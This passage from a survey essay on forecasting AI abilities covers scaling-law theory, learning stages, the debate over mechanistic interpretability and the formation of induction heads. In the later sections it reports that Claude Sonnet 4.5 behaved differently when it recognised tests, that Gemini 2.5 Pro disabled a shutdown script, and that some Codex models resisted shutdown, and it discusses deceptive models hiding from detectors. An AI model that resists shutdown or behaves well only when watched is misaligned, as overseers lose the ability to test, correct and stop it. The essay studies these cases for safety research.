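The formula depends on several assumptions. The inputs must be uncorrelated and equally variable, and the initial weights must line up with the patterns so that the patterns don't compete. Saxe and colleagues therefore simulated two networks that started from small random weights, one of them with nonlinear neurons. They trained both on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a kind of family tree. The formula approximated both networks reasonably well, though competition and nonlinearity delayed the learning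 somewhat. They warned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depended on the task. The more basic problem for a language model is that nobody knows how to extract a list of independent patterns and their strengths from a trillion words of text.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

A second model tackles the puzzle from the beginning of the subject, which is how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, each a fact or a skill, which they call quanta. They make three assumptions. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. And the frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law, so that the k-th most common one helps with a share of the text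 equal to

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose each piece of text calls for exactly one quantum, and that learning it cuts the loss on that text from b to a. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

 = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

 ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

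Replacing the sum of the remaining shares with an integral gives the last line, which is a power law even though each step in it is a jump.

If α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, a network with 10 quanta has a loss of about 0.058, one with 100 has a loss of about 0.006, and one with 1,000 has a loss of about 0.0006. Learning the thousandth quantum lowers the average loss by less than 0.000001, too little to see on a chart. But on the rare texts that need that quantum, the loss falls from 1 to 0, which would look like an emergent ability to anyone testing that skill.

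To derive scaling laws from quanta, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta in a network is then proportional to its size, N, and the loss above its floor falls as N^(−α). They also assume that a network needs a minimum number of relevant examples, m, to learn a quantum. A quantum with share p therefore appears once the training set has about m/p examples. If a skill helps with one passage in a million and takes 1,000 examples to learn, it should appear after about a billion passages. Researchers could then forecast abilities from the text alone, if they could estimate how often a skill that no model has yet would help with that text.

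The mechanism works in data designed to suit it. Michaud and colleagues created 500 tasks, each requiring a network to determine whether three particular positions in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of 1s. The tasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order from most to least common, and the average loss followed a power law.

Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues examined seven models from the Pythia family, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). Loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest, but the largest was off the trend. If that exponent is α, halving the loss above its floor takes roughly 4,000 times as many quanta. Michaud and colleagues found some words whose prediction improved abruptly at one size, but on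 most words the loss improved at several sizes. The theory can accommodate this if most words require many quanta. They concede that it might be simpler to suppose learning is gradual, and they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the abrupt improvements may be noise.

They then looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 words that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those for which training would change the parameters in similar directions, assuming that the model used the same mechanism to predict them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. Since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

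Later work gives the quantization model mixed support. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in the frequency of subtasks from a model of how data points cluster, which supports the third assumption, but it suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts how loss falls with size quite well but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training time. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws in transformers that learned to predict random walks on graphs, even where the correlations in the data followed no power law. So a smooth loss curve is not good evidence that a network is learning discrete skills. The quantization model shows by arithmetic alone that jumps and smooth loss are compatible, but whether language models learn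 this way is unsettled.

### Deriving a scaling exponent from text

A theory that explains scaling laws should predict their exponents, but for a long time no theory could do this for a language model trained on natural text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) now predicts them for the case where the amount of training text limits the model. Its formula uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer.

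These measurements might be enough because weak correlations take a lot of text to detect, so the amount of text limits how far back a model can usefully look, and the second measurement gives the benefit of looking further back. The formula has no adjustable constants. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia text, and the measured exponents closely matched the formula's predictions.

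This is the closest result so far to the goal of learning mechanics, a number derived from first principles that an experiment on real text could have contradicted. However, it covers loss, not abilities, and a developer can also get a good estimate of the exponent for a planned model by training a few small ones. The theory would have an advantage where small models give misleading estimates, for instance if it could predict how a different mixture of text would change the curve.

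### Singular learning theory

Another group of researchers hopes to explain abrupt learning through the shape of the loss around a solution. They use singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. In the two-weight network above, for example, any two weights whose product is 2, such as 1 and 2 or 0.5 and 4, perfectly represent a pattern of strength 2. Statisticians call a model regular if, roughly, every small change to its parameters changes its predictions, and singular if not. As *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) points out, most models in machine learning are singular, so textbook results that assume regularity don't apply to them.

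The theory's main quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how much room there is around a solution. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines it by volume. Take a small region around the solution and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings there whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In the two-weight network, the good settings form a strip along a curve, and the strip's width shrinks like the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. The network has two parameters but behaves as if it had one. In this sense λ counts the parameters that a solution really depends on, and a solution with a small λ is simple.

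Watanabe's theory uses λ to say which solution a learner will prefer. With n training examples, and to a first approximation, a solution with loss L has a score (its free energy) of

F ≈ nL + λ · ln n

and the learner favours the solution with the lowest score. Suppose a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one but a λ that is 10 lower. With few examples the crude solution wins, because its simplicity outweighs its errors. At about 9,100 examples the two scores are equal, and beyond that the accurate solution takes over. The learner's preferred behaviour changes abruptly although the data have only accumulated. When two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one wins, and *Patterning* (2026) relies on this to tell which of several equally accurate algorithms learning will favour.

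During training, researchers estimate λ by letting the parameters move slightly from their current values and measuring how much the loss rises. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses changes in the estimate to divide training into stages. A small language model went through five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow which, and then longer phrases, including some with gaps. In the third stage it began to form attention heads that attend to the previous token, and in the fourth it began to form induction heads, the components behind a general kind of copying. Researchers could not identify the main change in the fifth.

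The fifth stage shows that researchers can use a single number to detect that a network is reorganising itself, even when they don't know what to test for. Benchmarks can't do this. But researchers can't tell from the number what the network is learning, and they had to look inside the network to identify the other four stages. Nor can they use it to predict when one solution will replace another, because they would need the loss and λ of a solution that the network hasn't found yet.

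The theory also differs from how networks are trained in practice. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that singular models are best understood under Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings at once. Real training follows one path through them and may never reach the solution that the theory predicts. The definition of λ also assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is usually not true in the middle of training. Simon and colleagues think this community is pursuing the same goal as they are with different tools. That seems fair, since both groups still have to show that their results hold in large networks.

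### Two programmes and their results

In August 2025 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, launched a Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. It aims to find out how the structure of data, the process of learning and the design of a network together produce abilities such as reasoning. Its director is Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who co-wrote both the paper on linear networks and the one on deriving exponents (he is not the Ganguli of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*). The foundation lists 17 principal members, including physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and says that its collaborations receive up to $2 million a year for four years, which is very little by the standards of AI.

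The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation Annual Meeting*, the programme for the September 2026 meeting, describes the collaboration's first year. The main results include the theory of data-limited scaling laws. Michael Douglas of Harvard described the collaboration's first solvable models of reasoning, which show when longer reasoning helps, makes no difference or does harm. Cengiz Pehlevan, also at Harvard, reported that companies have adopted some of the collaboration's ideas for making training more efficient. Andrew Saxe presented a solvable model of training in several stages, including reinforcement learning. These results are mostly theories of simplified systems, with some measurements on real ones.

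The American defence research agency DARPA wants something more immediate. Its call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), usually shortened to AIQ, asks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. The programme has two phases of 18 months. Teams of theorists derive predictions, and separate teams test them on open models such as Llama. The work covers three levels:

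- single problems, where predictions should come within 5% of the measured value;
- whole classes of problems, such as those that call for the same ability;
- the choice of design, for example whether Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

In the call, DARPA states that abilities thought to emerge suddenly have been shown to result from improper scoring. This is still debated, and the claim is stronger than the one Schaeffer and his co-authors made. DARPA makes a better argument about generalization. In its summary of *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, it points out that a model may answer a question correctly and fail when somebody rewords it, so a test score alone doesn't guarantee that the model will answer the next question correctly.

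The results so far are mostly tools and partial methods. *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (Kitware, 2026) describes MAGNET, the open-source software Kitware uses to test the theorists' predictions on full-scale models. Researchers in the programme have also used AI to translate theories into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. But after a year, the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, said there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment" (Shafto, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*).

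One forecast that AIQ partly paid for is impressive, though it isn't the kind of result that the call had in mind. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with models too weak to score above zero on a test by giving them hints, such as the first part of a worked solution. Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, so even a weak model gives the forecaster something to measure. They fit one curve to model size and hint size together and then read off the prediction for a large model with no hint:

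accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of computing power, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve, and the other symbols are constants they fit to the data. In their best case, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. Using models with at most a thousandth of the target model's computing power, they predicted the target's GSM8K score to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law gave a prediction 13 points too low.

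This is a better version of forecasting from outside. The programme set out to find guarantees, but one of its clearest successes so far has come from careful curve fitting. The method does not derive the S-shaped curve from how networks learn, and it needs a test with known solutions.

### Could such a theory reach a full-size model?

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, including that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that deep learning has only recently worked well enough to supply phenomena worth explaining, that far more people are now looking, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. Their reply shows that past failure is weak evidence against a theory, but it doesn't give reason to expect that researchers will find one.

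Others object that language models are far more complicated than anything theorists can solve. Simon and colleagues agree that working up to them will take a long time. In the meantime, they point to "local theories" of small parts of the system, such as the rule for rescaling learning rates, which engineers use on large models although nobody has a theory of the whole. Another objection is that the structure of the data is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of the data and a theory of how a network learns from it. The work of Cagnetta and colleagues supports this reply, because it gets its exponents by measuring text.

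The most important objection for emergent behaviour is that theories of parameters are too fine-grained to explain what a model does. Simon and colleagues reply with their division into physics, biology and psychology, in which each level informs the next. They may be right, but forecasting deception, for example, would then require two steps. The theory would have to predict which features and circuits form, and interpretability researchers would have to show what those circuits make the model do. Nobody has yet done either for a large model. Biologists did not have to wait for physics in order to explain the cell, and nobody has been able to predict how a particular animal will behave from physics alone.

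Finally, some people expect AI to work out the theory before human researchers do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to suddenly solve the problem alone, and expect people working with AI to make the breakthroughs. That prediction is riskier now than it was in April 2026, because AI systems are solving open problems in mathematics. Their stronger point is that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems, whether people or AI discover it.

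So far the theory has only limited application to full-size models. It helps developers choose settings for them and explains some features of their training. The exact solutions apply to networks with no practical use, the derived exponents apply to modest models trained on limited text, and the five stages of learning apply to a small transformer. Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they name ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade, including solvable models that are nonlinear in both their data and their parameters, a usable theory of natural data, and scaling exponents for realistic settings. They advise newcomers to run simple experiments often and to value understanding over better benchmark scores.

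Another of the ten is a precise definition of a feature. Interpretability researchers can manage with a working definition because they can change a finished network and see what happens. A theorist who wants to predict that a network will form a particular feature, such as one for recognising that it is being tested, has to define it precisely before the network exists.

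## The view that internal understanding is out of reach or unnecessary

Interpretability researchers and learning theorists both expect that someone who knew enough about a network's parts could predict much of its overall behaviour. Sceptics respond with two claims that people often conflate. The first is that such predictions are impossible, or so laborious that nobody will ever make them. The second is that developers can make AI systems safe enough without them. Neither claim supports the other. Developers might be able to explain a network fully and still find it easier to control by cruder methods, and a network that nobody can explain might also be impossible to make safe.

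### Sensitivity to the starting point

Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that predicting a model's abilities before training is "very difficult and probably impossible". His argument begins with nonlinearity, meaning that a neuron's output is not simply proportional to its input. Nonlinearity lets a deep network learn more complicated patterns than a single layer could, but it also makes the result of training highly sensitive to the starting weights. Havlík concludes that we cannot analytically derive the abilities of the whole network from the behaviour of its neurons, or the behaviour of its neurons from those abilities.

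Nonlinearity alone isn't enough to support Havlík's conclusion. The equations that Saxe and colleagues solved for their two-weight network are nonlinear, and their solution still gives the time of each jump. Sensitivity to the starting weights is the more serious problem. Havlík's main evidence is the finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can matter as much as redrawing all of them.

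That finding comes from Summers and Dinneen's *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). They trained a 14-layer network to sort small pictures into ten categories, with every source of randomness held fixed. Then they trained it again after changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could register, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, one scored 90.0% and the other 90.12%.

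When they repeated this with many different tiny changes, the results varied roughly as much as they did with new starting weights. With new weights, accuracy typically varied by about 0.2 points from run to run, but any two networks disagreed on 10.7% of the test pictures. A small language model behaved similarly. Its perplexity was about 75 and varied by only 0.2, while pairs of models disagreed on 17.3% of their predictions. A tiny change to the starting weights therefore produces a network with nearly the same overall score, but its individual predictions differ from the original's about as much as those of two unrelated networks differ from each other.

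Havlík compares networks to the weather, but the comparison works against his conclusion, because averages over a season are predictable even when single days are not. Summers and Dinneen's networks are likewise predictable on average, even though their individual answers are not.

It isn't clear that training is chaotic in the strict sense, which requires small errors to grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, one of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 1 after about 33 days, and measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about three days. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for this pattern by training two copies of a network with identical randomness and nudging one of them once, at a chosen moment. Early in training, a nudge to a single weight reliably sent the copies to different solutions, but later the same nudge did not.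 The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially.

Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable again. Summers and Dinneen had reported that the beginning of training was not especially sensitive, because networks varied almost as much when the randomness started only after 50 of 500 passes. Both results can be right, because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the rest of training.

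Sensitivity limits only forecasts made before training, since the random seed can affect when an ability appears. If a harmful habit developed in one training run out of ten, even a perfect theory of the design and the data might predict only a one-in-ten chance of it, but a company that trains one very large model needs to know whether that model will develop the habit. Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots' replies vary mainly because developers add randomness to the choice of each word. Small rounding differences in the hardware also contribute a little.

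### Systems that one has to run

A second argument for impossibility applies even without chaos. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their future state is to go through every step.

The usual examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Suppose a cell turns black whenever exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row, and the first row contains a single black cell. The rows then follow the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so one can say immediately that two cells will be black after 1,024 steps. Other rules that are just as simple seem to allow no such shortcut. The philosopher Mark Bedau, whom Havlík quotes, called this lack of a shortcut "underivability except by simulation" and made it his definition of weak emergence. Simulating a neural network's training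 would mean carrying it out.

Havlík offers this only as a hypothesis about networks, and it is false for some quantities. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates from much smaller models, without needing the full training run. A system whose details are irreducible can still have regularities that coarse-graining reveals. Havlík acknowledges such regularities in networks, including the scaling laws, but doubts that anyone can derive them from the neurons.

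For a finished model, irreducibility would matter less than it does for the weather, because developers can repeat and vary a model's runs, while meteorologists cannot rerun a day's weather under different conditions. A developer can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, change one word and try again, and stop any output from reaching the outside world. If running a model is the only way to find out what it does, developers have reason to run more of these tests.

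Testing has limits, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. An agent that works for days among people and other programs also depends on surroundings that nobody can reproduce exactly. People would most want a shortcut in these cases, and the irreducibility argument doesn't prove that one is impossible.

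Most interpretability researchers look for features and circuits in a trained network and test them by experiment. They do not attempt the derivation that Havlík rules out. Havlík also wants to define emergence by how information is transformed inside the network, which researchers can hardly study without looking inside it.

### The case against mechanisms

The claim that safety doesn't require a full explanation is mostly about where to direct effort. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an early version of this claim, describes a talk on interpretability where a listener asked what the point was and the speaker struggled to answer.

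Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott developed this case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They note that an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. They suggest that if such a short explanation were possible, nobody would have needed such a large model. The argument is persuasive against explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but nobody needs to do that, since a short rule can describe one behaviour of a very large system.

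Their argument about exceptions is stronger. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases, which simple rules get wrong and which are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that captures only the main pattern may therefore leave out the part that matters most for safety.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a record of disappointing methods:

- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, produces images that strongly activate a neuron. The images are often too strange to interpret.
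- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision. In a 2020 test, they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. With a different set of sentences, the pattern vanished.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one skill in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
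- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in concluding that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their list includes saliency maps, which concern inputs rather than mechanisms, and omits Anthropic's circuit tracing, which had appeared two months earlier. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford answers such criticism with a list of practical gains. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But these gains are mostly in performance, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly concerned with safety.

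They don't want researchers to stop looking inside models. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons without asking how each neuron contributes. In its simplest form, researchers record a layer's activity while the model reads two contrasting sets of text, for instance honest and dishonest statements, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activity (honest) − average activity (dishonest)

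They can then watch how strongly the pattern v appears, or change the model's activity x while it works:

x′ = x + α·v

A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative one weakens it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest, more resistant to manipulation and less able to use dangerous knowledge. They also note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that no single component matters very much. But their argument about exceptions also applies here, because a single pattern for honesty is a drastic summary and could easily miss an unusual form of deception.

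### Nanda's change of mind

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so his doubts carried particular weight. In his personal essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he rejects a version of Amodei's case for looking inside models that he used to accept. The argument is that a deceptive AI can fake its words much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda thinks this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check them against. Proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is harder still, because researchers who find none may have missed it.

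One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Others replied that existing explanations covered at most 20–50% of even the small parts they addressed, and that a reconstruction could carry hidden information in its exact numerical values.

Nanda expects no method to be highly reliable against a system far more intelligent than people, where highly reliable tentatively means a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommends combining imperfect defences that fail in different ways. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of deceptive models would together miss only 4%, but they would still miss 20% if both failed on the same models. Even with full independence, it would take five such checks to miss fewer than one model in a thousand. Interpretability could be valuable because its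 mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". A probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a fitted number, adds the results and turns the total into a probability, for example that a request is harmful. It needs little enough computation to run constantly, but it explains almost nothing about the model. Nanda also said that he did not want the field to shrink drastically.

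### Judging interpretability by useful tasks

In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses a goal that matters for safety and a "proxy task", a measurable problem in current models that stands in for that goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, including some that don't look inside the model.

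The team had learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed a network's activity, but nobody knew how useful a given improvement in accuracy was. The researchers tested classifiers built from features and found that they mostly performed no better on unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

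Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity for this recognition, then subtracted the pattern while the model worked. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team concedes that the pattern could have included something related to misbehaviour, which would have inflated the figure, but doubts that this happened.

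This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, because nobody had to know how the model recognised a test. It is also evidence against relying on behaviour alone, since behavioural tests had found nothing wrong.

In another case, reading the model's written reasoning was enough to predict its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers predicted that a clearer prompt would fix the problem, and once they stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Some of OpenAI's Codex models later resisted shutdown occasionally even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation did not hold for every model.

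### Replies from the ambitious side

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing for himself, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may last, but nobody knows what will break it. Knowing why a method works gives some idea of whether it will work on the next model, a kind of forecast that probes and steering do not provide.

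Gao also thinks the ambitious programme is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in small models trained to be easy to interpret. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests yet devised for explanations, and that full understanding "might not even be possible".

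A commenter on the essay argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowledge of the whole network, because something elsewhere in it could overturn the answer. The commenter asked how a programme that settles for more robust answers differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter replied that it may hold up better when developers use an internal signal to decide which models to keep or how to train them. This favours models that don't trigger the signal, including any that hide what it was meant to detect. Researchers who understand the mechanism have a better chance of noticing.

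Others object to judging science by its immediate uses. Commenting on the DeepMind announcement, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another participant replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the chosen metric replaces understanding. The DeepMind team had itself warned of this, giving the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly by catching open admissions but misses strategic deception.

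The disagreement rests partly on whether AI reasoning consists of processes people can grasp, which nobody has settled. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that this is merely an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, but they too call this a hypothesis. The DeepMind team's impression is that networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress.

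In 2026 Anthropic's team moved towards the pragmatists, while Cammarata's essay revived hopes for the ambitious programme. Monitoring models' written reasoning, one of the pragmatists' favourite tools, has become weaker now that models depend less on that reasoning. In 2025 Nanda had ranked such monitoring above interpretability as a safeguard for the first very powerful systems.

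## Do abilities appear suddenly, and can their timing be forecast?

The disagreement about forecasting starts with disagreement about what a jump in ability is. If a jump reflects a change in the network rather than the way its answers are scored, it should still appear under a different metric, and researchers should be able to find out what changed. Most of the good evidence comes from following single networks through training, because developers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as often as they like, whereas most model families come in only a handful of sizes.

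### How two attention heads continue a pattern

The best-understood jump in language models is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in 34 transformers. One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions Mrs Dursley several times. When a model reads "Mrs" again, two heads in different layers combine to predict "Dursley" (treated here as one token):

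1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, has added to each token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" therefore carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for tokens that followed "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and makes that word more likely to come next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. It normally needs at least two layers, because the second attention head uses the first head's output.

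Olsson and colleagues compared the formation of induction heads with learning from context, which they measured by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 for the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and remained there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads also formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

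Strict scoring can't explain this jump, because loss is a continuous measure. The change even showed up as a small bump in the overall training loss. The models also got worse at some predictions, such as the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". This is what one would expect if they had begun to continue patterns.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the attention mechanism so that a single head could take account of the preceding token. One-layer models, which otherwise improved little, then improved substantially, and deeper models improved earlier. Switching off the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all their learning from context. The researchers did not run this test on the largest models and had only 15 checkpoints for them, so another mechanism may have formed at the same time and contributed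 to the improvement. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite later research that credits different heads with learning a task from worked examples.

### Same size, different outcomes

All the multi-layer models in that experiment went through the change. Other abilities appear in some training runs and not in others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. Larger networks were more likely to be in the successful group.

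Researchers usually train one network at each size, so a chart of performance against size depends partly on the random seed used for each network. If the smaller networks happen to get seeds that fail and the larger ones get seeds that succeed, the chart shows a jump. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave a sudden rise across sizes and others gave a nearly straight line.

An average over many seeds can rise smoothly even though hardly any single run is average. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 0%, and that the chance of success rises steadily with size:

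| Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 0% or 90% |
| 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average goes up by 18 points at each step, but no run ever scores 45%.

The real results looked much like this, except that no two-layer network succeeded and a distinct group of successful networks appeared at three layers. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity for the task, which is well below the size at which most runs succeed. So there may be a threshold like the one Wei and colleagues described, but a chart of single runs is likely to show it at too large a size.

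The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so marking answers right or wrong had not created them.

Because repeating the experiment with full-size language models would have been too expensive, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values and trained 80 such versions on news articles mixed with questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored close to zero and others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. The loss on the exam also split into groups, while the ordinary training loss did not. With a model three times as large, every version scored at or above the level of guessing. The successful versions had mostly learned to answer in the required format. This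 is a modest ability, but learning the same format accounts for some of the famous jumps in scores on this exam.

A failed run may also have learned a different rule. In a test of turning statements into questions, most six-layer networks learned the grammatical rule, but some scored zero because they consistently followed a simpler rule based on word order.

Given these results, the measurement argument is only partly right. Strict scoring does exaggerate jumps, because the chance of getting every token right is the product of many probabilities, which can make steady progress look sudden. Forecasters may also still be able to predict the average score across training runs with different random seeds. But any one model comes from a single run, so they have to estimate the chance that the run succeeds as well as the score it would get if it did.

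### Locating a jump and bringing it forward

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues at New York University investigated what networks learn when they gain an ability that depends on the seed. They used the Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, which have ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints for each seed.

The researchers used single prompts with one correct next token, so there were no probabilities to multiply. They looked first at the final checkpoint. If the network's top prediction was correct there, they tried a checkpoint halfway through training, then one in the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This search takes about eight checks instead of 154. It works only if the network keeps giving the right answer once it has found it, which they confirmed for their tasks.

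In the string-repetition test, all ten networks succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller ones never did. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. But most of these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens for Pythia, so the apparent jump may be a steep but gradual rise.

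The transplant that brought the ability forward worked like this:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that answered correctly and recorded where each head directed its attention.
2. They ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint and made one head at a time attend in the recorded way, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. They picked the 16 heads that did most to raise the probability of the correct token and imposed all 16 patterns together.

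The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the later one's performance. On one prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", one of the heads attended heavily to "John" before the jump and almost entirely to "Mary" afterwards.

However, each recorded pattern comes from a single prompt and already points to that prompt's answer, so the transplant did not give the earlier checkpoint a general ability to locate answers in prompts.

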